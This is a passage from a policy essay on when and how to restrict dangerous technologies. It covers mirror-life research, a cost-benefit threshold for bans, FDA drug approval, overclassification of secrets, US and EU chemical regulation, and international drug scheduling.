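In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described the dilemma that NIH partly escaped by starting with strict rules. A young technology is easy to control, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, factories, jobs and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law journal article, people know little at first because new technologies are still changing and show their effects only when used on a large scale.

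Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct later, so that they would keep some control over a technology even after it had spread. A city that buys buses can change its plans more cheaply than one that digs an underground railway. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, later re-examined his ideas in light of concerns about accountability and public engagement. Making decisions easy to reverse does not meet those concerns, because a few experts who answer to nobody may still be making the decisions.

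His remedy also assumes that the first mistake leaves time for a correction. The case against mirror life is that it might not.

### The warning of December 2024

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use only one form of each. Their DNA is right-handed, and their proteins are made from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep wild bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape them all, infecting people, animals and plants and spreading like an invasive species.

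*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out this danger in the journal Science. The 38 scientists who wrote it included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity. Some had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They judged that the technology was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major advances. Two of them estimated 10 to 30 years in a 2025 article for Think Global Health. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) gave the same range.

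The scientists in effect recommended a default-deny rule for one small field, under which nobody would create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked governments not to permit research with that goal and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror building blocks.

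They did not trust containment, because even high-security laboratories have accidents and others could later remove any safeguard built into the organism. New drugs or resistant crops might protect some patients and farms, but nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems.

### Two years of argument

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. A prohibition on mirror life was proposed only a few years later, although no one had built a mirror cell and there had been no accident.

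In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a meeting at Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris that June, and many felt that self-regulation was not enough, according to the Slashdot news report *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before anyone could make a mirror organism.

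Ireland (2026) reported in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders had refused to support research aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026 there was still no sign of a general moratorium. The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous pathogen research included mirror organisms in a footnote.

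Some scientists think the danger is remote or exaggerated. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) quoted one expert who did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making mirror life. But Adamala and colleagues also thought the technology was far off, and saw this as a chance to act before anyone had it.

The biochemist David Perrin disputed the danger in the BBC Science Focus article "Mirror life is a very, very bad idea" (2026). He cited animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. Adamala and colleagues had cited experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both sides are extrapolating from individual molecules to a living cell that nobody has observed, so the disagreement may last until someone runs better experiments.

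Perrin also argued that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), only a few existing antibiotics would be likely to work against mirror bacteria. Even if Perrin is right, antibiotics that cure patients cannot clear a bacterium from the world's soil and oceans.

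The people who raised the alarm have also organised much of the debate. Eleven of them made up the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop in September 2025. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel discussion in Geneva, links the campaign to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. These connections are not evidence against the warning, and the workshop included other views. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants reported that significant evidence was lacking and that opinions about the threat varied.

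### Where to draw the line

Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror biology was in one way easier to judge than other technologies. He said that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the reverse is true of mirror bacteria. It is harder to decide what to do about everything in between.

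A ban on all mirror molecules would leave the widest margin of safety but block the most useful work. The body breaks these molecules down slowly and is less likely to mount an immune response to them, so drugs made from them could last longer. Researchers also use them to work out the structure of proteins, and are exploring uses in sensors and data storage. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce or evolve, and WHO describes them as "not a focus of concern". Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on mirror-molecule research that does not aim to create a mirror bacterium.

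Banning only the complete mirror organism would give up very few benefits, because its main foreseeable use is to produce mirror molecules, which chemists could make in other ways. But under this ban, a laboratory could still lawfully complete every step but the last. Oehm warned against drawing the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk.

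Most of the disagreement is about components, especially the mirror ribosome. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins, and a mirror version could make it easier to manufacture mirror proteins without living cells. It would also be an important step towards a mirror organism. The 2024 article proposed restrictions on complete genomes and sets of proteins but did not name ribosomes. By February 2026, according to WHO, some scientists considered mirror ribosomes a red line.

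Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. One speaker at the National Academies workshop thought making one might be a red line, while others asked how many obstacles would remain after that. If chemists can make enough mirror protein without ribosomes, as WHO thinks possible, a ban would mainly deprive researchers of a convenient tool and some basic science. If they can't, a ban might delay or prevent useful medicines.

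Other proposals don't single out a component. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a summary of an expert discussion, distinguishes individual molecules from any biological unit that can replicate itself. DNA suppliers could sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but refuse orders for a large part of a genome. Fady would begin with a moratorium on research explicitly intended to advance mirror cells. Like the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this moratorium would burden few honest researchers, but it would not stop someone who made a mirror ribosome for another reason.

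Any of these lines would need careful definition. The bioethicist Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that early bans on human cloning in the 1990s had often covered pure laboratory work, although the concern was cloned babies. Restrictions on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often also covered embryo research because they defined a fetus as anything after conception.

Charo also wanted criteria for ending a pause. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on human genome editing advised a moratorium until there was an undefined "societal consensus". She considered this a ban in effect. The "compelling evidence" needed to permit mirror life is similarly vague. Fady's centre is helping to make it more specific by funding antibiotic and immune-response experiments that do not require a mirror cell.

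Early judgements can also be too severe. Charo recalled that a US threat assessment in 2016 listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later assessments called it an emerging technology to watch and eventually dropped it.

The classification of mirror life would need continual revision even if everyone agreed never to create it. Adamala and colleagues asked for regular reviews because scientific progress could open new ways of making a mirror organism. If mirror organisms are banned, somebody must therefore keep deciding which tools and materials bring people too close to making one.

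### What an enforcer could do late

A narrow global enforcer would remove much of one half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of controlling a technology once it is widely used. It could let a technology spread, wait for evidence of harm and then shut it down, and the industry selling it could not block the decision. Acting late would still hurt some people, such as patients who relied on a banned drug. For harms that build up slowly and stop when the activity stops, the enforcer could reasonably permit more at the start than a weaker regulator could.

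The enforcer would have to decide about mirror life early, when it knew least, because its power would not help if the first mirror bacterium to escape did irreversible damage. Closing every laboratory in the world would not remove the organism from the soil. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, which might help the enforcer find a small leak in time, but detection would not be enough once the bacteria had spread widely.

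Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct seems to favour a ban here. An authority can lift a ban on mirror organisms, but might never be able to recall an organism after its release. If the ban were a mistake, people would lose the benefits only while it lasted. Yet an enforcer could use the same reasoning to forbid any research that somebody could imagine causing an irreversible disaster. To prevent this, its founders would have to say how probable a disaster must be to justify a ban.

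A powerful enforcer might nevertheless need a shorter list than today's governments do. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that mirror life could pose a global catastrophic risk no matter who creates it, and that lasting prevention requires cooperation with rivals, especially China. Governments that cannot inspect one another's laboratories have good reason to ban even components that are far from a complete organism. An enforcer that could watch every laboratory might allow mirror ribosomes and reliably stop anyone from putting them into a cell, which was Fady's condition for accepting them. Scientists could then do more kinds of research, but under much closer surveillance.

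### Ćirković's map of dangerous technologies

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed identifying dangerous technologies before anyone invents them, so that they can be left uninvented. He objected that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look almost random. Researchers would draw a technology tree, like those in strategy games, showing which earlier inventions each technology depends on, and mark the branches that could threaten civilisation. Ćirković considers such a map a prerequisite for curbing any line of research.

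The mapmakers would include technologies that nobody can build yet by using exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and what human scientists could plausibly achieve. They could combine it with patent analysis, surveys of experts and computer models. Ćirković compared the mapmakers to a good car mechanic, who cannot describe each of a car's thousands of parts but understands how they work together well enough to find the fault.

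Mirror life suggests that some dangerous technologies can be identified before they exist. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala, who once worked towards mirror cells, said she could list what needed to happen to build one. She and her colleagues also wrote a technical report of about 300 pages on the feasibility and risks without making a mirror cell. They identified a possible black ball at least a decade before anyone could build it.

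But mirror life is unusually easy to assess in advance. A mirror bacterium would be the reflection of a familiar one, so biologists can predict that, given suitable food, it would function identically in isolation. They are much less sure how it would behave among other organisms, and that behavior determines whether it is a black ball. Participants in the National Academies workshop were still asking whether it could survive in nature and whether predators would eat it.

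Experiments with mirror molecules can answer some of these questions, but SBS's *'Existential threat'* reports that some experts say many of the risks may become clear only if someone creates the organism. Mapmakers may therefore be able to work out how to reach a technology without knowing how dangerous it would be.

Inventions that rely on undiscovered principles would be even harder, because nobody could map even the route to them. Ćirković replies that every technology develops through steps that engineers can explain, usually in terms of existing or neighbouring technologies. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the map is impossible, and cites experts who misjudged what was possible. Orville Wright said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris, and in 1949 John von Neumann thought computers had reached their limits.

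These examples count against Ćirković's proposal as well as for it. Wright and von Neumann were leading experts making forecasts about their own fields, and a map of future technologies would depend on such forecasts. The comparison with a mechanic has a similar weakness, since mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down.

The people classifying technologies could fill some of the gaps in the evidence by doing the dangerous research themselves, as the 1946 consultants wanted the atomic authority to do. Otherwise they would have to classify some technologies as dangerous on incomplete evidence, and an enforcer that relied on their classifications might block those technologies before anyone could show that they were safe.

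## Medicines and industrial chemicals: which way to err, and what to presume

Regulators of medicines and industrial chemicals also must decide before they know enough, but they make many such decisions a year, and some of their mistakes are discovered. The FDA keeps a medicine off the American market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. For decades, American law let companies sell most industrial chemicals until someone showed that they did harm. Whether either presumption is reasonable depends on how much suspicion should justify a ban.

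### How much suspicion justifies a ban

Suppose that banning a safe technology costs people a benefit B, and that allowing a dangerous one costs them a loss L. Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous. A ban does damage only if the technology was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Permission does damage only if the technology was dangerous, so its expected cost is p × L. A ban is the cheaper choice when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

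p > B / (B + L)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If L is 2,000 times B, the threshold is 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05 per cent, so the authority should ban even a technology that is 99.9 per cent likely to be safe.

Suppose an authority with this threshold receives 10,000 proposals and cannot tell which 10 are dangerous. Each proposal has a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, twice the threshold, so the authority should ban them all.

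If the authority has a test that catches 99 per cent of dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones, it will on average ban 9.9 dangerous proposals and 499.5 safe ones. About 98 per cent of the banned proposals are therefore safe. The bans are still justified, because a flagged proposal has a 1.9 per cent chance of being dangerous, nearly 40 times the threshold. An unflagged proposal has about a 0.001 per cent chance, so the authority can let it go ahead.

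| Policy | Proposals banned | Safe ones among them | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | 20,000 B |
| Ban everything | 10,000 | 9,990 | 9,990 B |
| Ban what the test flags | about 509 | about 500 | about 700 B |
| Ban what a better test flags (1 per cent of safe proposals wrongly flagged) | about 110 | about 100 | about 300 B |

A list of mostly safe technologies is therefore not evidence of abuse, since real dangers are rare and the authority has to ban many safe technologies to catch them. How many it bans depends on its test. With the same mandate and the same fear of disaster, an authority would ban 10,000 proposals without a test and 110 with a good one, so spending on better tests also gives researchers more freedom.

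Without a test for danger, the choice between banning all proposals and allowing them all depends on a guess about how many are dangerous. An increase from four dangerous proposals in 10,000 to six would justify banning them all instead of allowing them all. Nobody knows the rate for future inventions nearly that precisely.

### When the possible loss has no limit

For a technology that could end civilisation, L might be far more than 2,000 times B. In the example, once L exceeds about 95,000 times B, even the proposals that pass the first test are too risky, and the authority should ban all 10,000 again. A more sensitive test would raise that limit. But if L is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the authority should ban everything unless it has a test that never misses a danger.

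This conclusion depends on holding B fixed while L grows. But a forbidden technology might have prevented a catastrophe, as a new way of making vaccines might stop a pandemic. If banning a safe technology carries a probability q of a loss as large as L, then B is at least q × L, and the threshold cannot fall below q / (1 + q), or roughly q, however large L becomes. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the world will need the technology to survive, a ban is justified only if the chance that the technology is dangerous is at least about 1 in 100,000.

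Estimating q is as hard as estimating p. But an authority that estimates only the danger of allowing each technology, and not the danger of doing without it, will ban too much even if its only goal is to prevent catastrophes.

### The official's own losses

The formula counts everyone's losses, but the official who decides may give more weight to losses that would bring blame. When a regulator approves a drug that kills people, newspapers can name the victims and legislators can hold hearings. Few people connect a patient's death from disease with the earlier rejection of a drug that would have worked. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center likewise argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. Both organisations favour free markets and would probably want lighter regulation anyway, but regulators do have the incentive they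 describe.

An official who is punished for a missed danger but not for a mistaken ban is acting as if B were close to zero. The threshold then falls almost to zero, even for a product that could do only moderate harm. From outside, this looks much like the caution that the formula justifies. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the official relaxes the standard when the possible harm is smaller, the benefit is larger or tests improve. The formula calls for this, but an official who is avoiding punishment has no reason to do it.

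### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, pregnant women in dozens of countries took the sedative thalidomide, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Almost none were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more evidence and withheld approval. Although the existing law had worked, the disaster persuaded Congress to pass a stricter one in 1962.

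Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and from 1962 they also had to prove that it was effective, although thalidomide's danger had nothing to do with whether it worked as a sedative. Congress had already been investigating drug prices, advertising and weak evidence of effectiveness, and the thalidomide disaster won enough votes to pass reforms that went well beyond the problem it had exposed. The law also required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. Previously they could start selling it if the agency did not object in time, usually within 60 days.

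The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's effects in 1973. American companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. According to *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion of new drugs that did not work. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

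The number of new drugs clearly fell, but it is less certain how much of the fall the law caused. Research productivity also fell in Britain's drug industry during the 1960s, though by less, and thalidomide had probably made companies and doctors everywhere more cautious. Eight years of data also cannot show the value of preventing a disaster that might happen once in several decades. This matters even more for a narrow global enforcer, which exists to prevent very rare events. Comparing the drugs lost with the disasters that happened to occur in those years could make almost any precaution against a rare catastrophe look wasteful.

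### One threshold for every disease

If the FDA followed the formula, it would accept weaker evidence for a drug against a deadly, untreatable disease than for one against a milder disease. The usual standard for a clinical trial allows an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated, disease by disease, the chance that would do patients the least harm overall.

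*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, sets out the method in detail. It models a trial in which half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. It assumes the drug is equally likely to be effective or to be useless with side effects. If the regulator approves a useless drug, every patient suffers the side effects, which count as 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). If the regulator rejects an effective drug, every patient is left with the disease.

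The model rates each disease on the same scale, using American figures for 2010. It adds the deaths from the disease to the years lived with disability from it, weighted by the severity of the disability, and divides the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The model also counts the harm to trial participants who take a useless drug, and the harm to everyone else when a larger trial delays an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo then calculated the trial size and approval threshold that minimised the expected harm for 25 leading causes of death.

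| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug (usual standard: 2.5 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9 per cent |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6 per cent |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1 per cent |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8 per cent |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3 per cent |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2 per cent |

The usual standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. The version published in 2019 gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

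These results are weaker evidence that officials act to avoid blame than they first appear. The sample consists of leading causes of death, where a strict standard is most likely to look wrong, and an official concerned only with avoiding blame would be unlikely to be too lax about diabetes. The results fit better with a conventional standard that nobody had adjusted for each disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that medicine took its usual statistical standards from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less harm.

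According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA may also accept a greater risk that a drug will fail when patients have no other options. Its decisions therefore probably vary more than the 2.5 per cent standard suggests.

The model also doesn't show how companies would respond if the FDA adopted the new thresholds. If more than a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer could pass, companies might test more drugs that they expected to fail. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) took companies' incentives into account, assuming that a drug's final trials cost $50 million, and still found that the FDA should loosen its standard in one of the cases it examined. Its model was simplified too, and left out lawsuits and reluctant insurers, which also discourage companies from selling useless drugs.

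The FDA has since become more open to the statistics behind such models. In 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies that want the flexibility of these methods must evaluate their trial designs more thoroughly in advance.

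### AIDS patients

In the 1980s, people with AIDS drew attention to the harm caused by delays in making new drugs available. They were dying, knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and had organised. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Later that month the agency issued rules, already in preparation, recognising that patients with life-threatening illnesses would accept greater risks. In 1992 it began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, if companies continued to study them.

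HIV/AIDS has a fairly strict threshold of 2.8 per cent in the table because effective treatments existed by 2010. With the death rates of the 1980s, the same method would have given a much higher threshold, so the patients were asking for something close to the method's result.

Some of them also joined buyers' clubs that imported unapproved drugs, rather than simply wait. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) argues that any estimate of the costs and benefits of drug regulation is incomplete if it leaves out the unsafe or ineffective treatments that people use before the FDA approves something better. Mulligan also found that the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because it helped the wider economy.

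### Government secrets

Officials who classify US government documents face similar one-sided incentives. An official who lets a damaging secret out may lose their career, while one who classifies a harmless memo rarely suffers for it. They also face much weaker opposition, because the people who might have used the memo usually don't know it exists.

Insiders have long thought that the result is heavy overclassification, meaning that officials restrict more than security requires. Rodney McDaniel, who served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, estimated that only about 10 per cent of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said the same of about three-quarters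 of the classified material he had read for it. These are guesses by people who saw different documents, but all imply that overclassification is common.

An appeals panel drawn from several agencies provides firmer evidence. It has released at least part of the disputed text in roughly 70 per cent of the documents it has ruled on, which shows that a second reader with access to the evidence often disagrees with the first. We can't infer that 70 per cent of all secrets are unnecessary, because people appeal against the most doubtful decisions and some secrets become harmless with age.

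Nobody has a reliable recent count of classification decisions. Agencies reported about 95 million in 2012 and about 49 million in 2017, most of which carried an existing classification over into a new document. The government's oversight office then stopped publishing the count because it did not trust the agencies' figures. Classification cost more than $18 billion in 2017. In 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were undermining national security by making it harder to share information.

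Hasty releases do harm too. In March 2025, more than 61 years after President Kennedy's assassination, the National Archives published tens of thousands of pages about it, many previously released only with redactions. The files exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, some of them still alive. Officials had kept too much secret for too long, and then failed to protect personal details that still needed protection.

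### Chemicals: on sale until someone objects

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the market without requiring anyone to test them. The Environmental Protection Agency could order tests, but first it had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. The agency often needed test results to justify ordering them. Over the next three decades or so, it required testing of about 200 of these chemicals and restricted five. Its best-known attempt at a ban, on most uses of asbestos, took ten years to prepare, and an appeals court overturned most of it in 1991.

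Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but until 2016 they could go ahead if the agency did not act. Congress reversed this presumption that year, so the EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone can make it. The deadline is still 90 days, but the agency misses it for the vast majority of new chemicals, according to a statement at a House hearing published by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. These delays now keep new chemicals off the market, including, according to the statement, safer alternatives to chemicals already in use.

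Existing chemicals remain hard to restrict. On 15 September 2026 the court that had overturned the asbestos ban struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. The court sent the matter back to the agency without declaring the solvent safe. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the EPA must support such decisions with substantial evidence and cannot dismiss information in its files without a robust justification. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the EPA was also late in deciding whether to grant a petition alleging that chemicals in consumer laundry detergents pose an unreasonable risk.

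In January 2026 House Republicans published a draft bill that would make it harder for the EPA to extend its reviews (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). It would also give priority to new chemicals with evidence of health or safety benefits (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law*). Democrats objected that the draft would weaken protection. As the November elections approached, Congress postponed the changes and extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) only until 11 December (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

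### Europe's "no data, no market"

The European Union adopted a different presumption in 2006 with a law called REACH. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data, under the slogan "no data, no market". Companies had ten years to register existing chemicals and submitted nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* These covered far fewer chemicals, since several companies often register the same one.

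REACH is only partly a default-deny law. A company must provide data before selling a chemical, but doesn't have to wait for an official to declare it safe. The European Chemicals Agency checks some of the files afterwards. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) summarises the agency's work from 2021 to 2025, when it evaluated more than 10,000 files and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information. Plainly, many companies had entered the market without all the required data. Companies still registered an average of 361 new substances a year, so the duty to supply data has clearly not stopped new chemistry, although some companies may have given up on other substances because of the cost.

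Restrictions are much rarer. The agency received 14 proposals for restrictions in those five years. Its list of substances of very high concern had 253 entries by 2025. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counted 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages of evaluation. A restriction can range from a rule on safe handling to a near-total ban, and one entry can cover a whole family of chemicals. The largest current proposal covers PFAS, a group of thousands of persistent chemicals found in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam.

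For some of the most worrying substances, REACH switches to banning use by default, and companies need permission for each use. The agency received about 230 applications over five years. Nearly 90 per cent concerned chromium compounds, and these applications caused a severe backlog.

A duty to supply data can also be meaningless if nobody enforces it. Britain copied REACH when it left the EU, but gave companies extra time to provide the data. Most of the files submitted by the end of 2025 contained little information, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, and HSE completed checks on only 13 that year.

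The EU had planned to tighten REACH, but suspended the reform on 27 April 2026, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules* reported that officials did not want to add to the uncertainty facing an industry struggling with high energy costs and Asian competition. The Commission can still amend the law's annexes without sending a new law through the European Parliament and the Council. It said the PFAS restriction might come by the end of the year.

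### Choosing a presumption

A presumption matters most for whatever the classifier has not yet examined. The FDA reviews a few dozen new drugs a year, and sales of a successful drug can pay for its trials. Nobody could have tested 62,000 industrial chemicals to that standard without shutting down much of manufacturing in the meantime.

Research projects, like industrial chemicals, are more numerous than medicines, and they have even less funding behind them than the chemicals do. A laboratory usually has no product to sell and could not pay to prove that a proposed experiment is safe, so a default-deny rule for all research would effectively ban most of it. Such a rule is more practical for a small, well-defined field, such as mirror organisms or the AI methods that a proposed treaty would prohibit unless they are on a whitelist.

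For most other research, an enforcer could follow REACH and require researchers to report their plans and what they know about the risks, then let them proceed unless it objects. This would catch fewer dangers than default-deny, because some dangerous work would begin before anyone had read the report. It would also give the enforcer files on nearly all of science, which it could later use to extend its controls.

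### What keeps caution from becoming a general ban

A deadline protects applicants only if something happens when the classifier misses it. Before 2016, companies could go ahead if the EPA had not objected within its 90 days. Congress tried another approach for medicines in 1992, when it let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting target review times. The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. An enforcer could not safely allow a possible black ball just because an official was late, but its founders could require that overdue cases go to a second office and that the first explain the delay in public.

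Officials should also have to estimate what people lose through a ban, including any protection against other disasters. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the authority's threshold is reasonable. Isakov and colleagues show that such estimates are possible for known diseases, but the benefits of research that has not yet led to a product are much harder to estimate.

Appeals can help even when missed dangers are very harmful. Suppose the authority in the earlier example applies a second, independent test of the same quality to the 509 proposals it would have banned. The second test clears about 475 safe proposals and, on average, a tenth of a dangerous one. If L is 2,000 times B, the expected loss falls from about 700 B to about 420 B. But if L is more than about 4,800 times B, releasing the cleared proposals does more harm than good. The second test must also be independent,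 because reviewers who shared the Castle Bravo scientists' assumption about lithium would have repeated their mistake.

Appeals can be used to challenge approvals as well as bans. In August 2026 two campaign groups asked a court to overturn the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). An enforcer's court could likewise hear from people who thought the enforcer had missed a danger. Where the harm might be irreversible, it would make sense to keep a ban in place during the appeal, provided the court had to decide quickly.

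The people who would benefit from a technology also need a voice, as AIDS patients showed. They could campaign because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. If an enforcer bans a line of research early, no one is waiting for a particular drug, because no one has designed it yet. The enforcer's founders could appoint advocates for these future users, but the advocates would need access to the same evidence as the officials and a right to appeal.

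## International drug control: one body lists, others enforce

The FDA and the EPA decide which products are too dangerous to sell and enforce their own decisions. International drug control divides these jobs. Experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) assess a substance, the 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on whether to control it, and each country's police and customs officers enforce the result. Nearly every country takes part, and LIMSWiki's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* lists 186 parties to the main treaty as of 2022. This system could be a starting point for preventing a narrow global enforcer from deciding for itself which technologies are dangerous.

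### How a drug gets onto the list

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers drugs with effects like those of cannabis, cocaine and opium. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers others, including LSD and amphetamines. Both treaties permit listed drugs only for medical and scientific purposes and sort them into four schedules, but the numbering differs. Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty places extra restrictions on certain drugs already in Schedule I, while Schedule IV of the 1971 treaty carries the lightest controls.

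*Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, sets out the steps for scheduling a substance. A government or WHO sends the UN Secretary-General a proposal with supporting evidence. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of independent specialists, then reviews how likely people are to abuse the substance, how much harm it does and how useful it is as a medicine. Governments comment, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on each substance separately.

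| | 1961 treaty | 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission can do | Accept or reject the change WHO recommends | Add, move or remove a drug, even against WHO's advice |
| Majority | More than half of the members voting for or against | Two-thirds of all members, so at least 36 of 53 |
| When control begins | When each state receives notice | 180 days after the notice |
| Time to ask for a review | 90 days | 180 days |

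Abstentions do not count under the 1961 rule, but under the 1971 rule they have the same effect as votes against. The UN's Economic and Social Council hears requests for review of the Commission's decisions and can reverse them.

The United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) leaves the factual questions to WHO's scientists, whose assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". WHO must find that a substance can cause dependence and affect the brain in certain ways, such as causing hallucinations, or that it resembles a listed drug in its abuse and ill effects. It must also find enough evidence that people abuse the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that warrants international control. Whether a problem "warrants" control is partly a value judgement, but the treaty gives that question to the scientists too. The Commission then weighs economic,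 social, legal and administrative factors, and could accept that a drug is addictive but leave it off the list because controls would do more harm.

The International Narcotics Control Board monitors how governments apply the controls. Governments send it estimates of the drugs they need and statistics on what they make and trade. The Board has no police, but it can criticise a government in public and recommend that other countries stop trading controlled drugs with it. Under a third treaty, from 1988, the Board also assesses the chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs, so it helps to write the list of controlled chemicals as well as monitor them.

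### Cannabis: a majority of two

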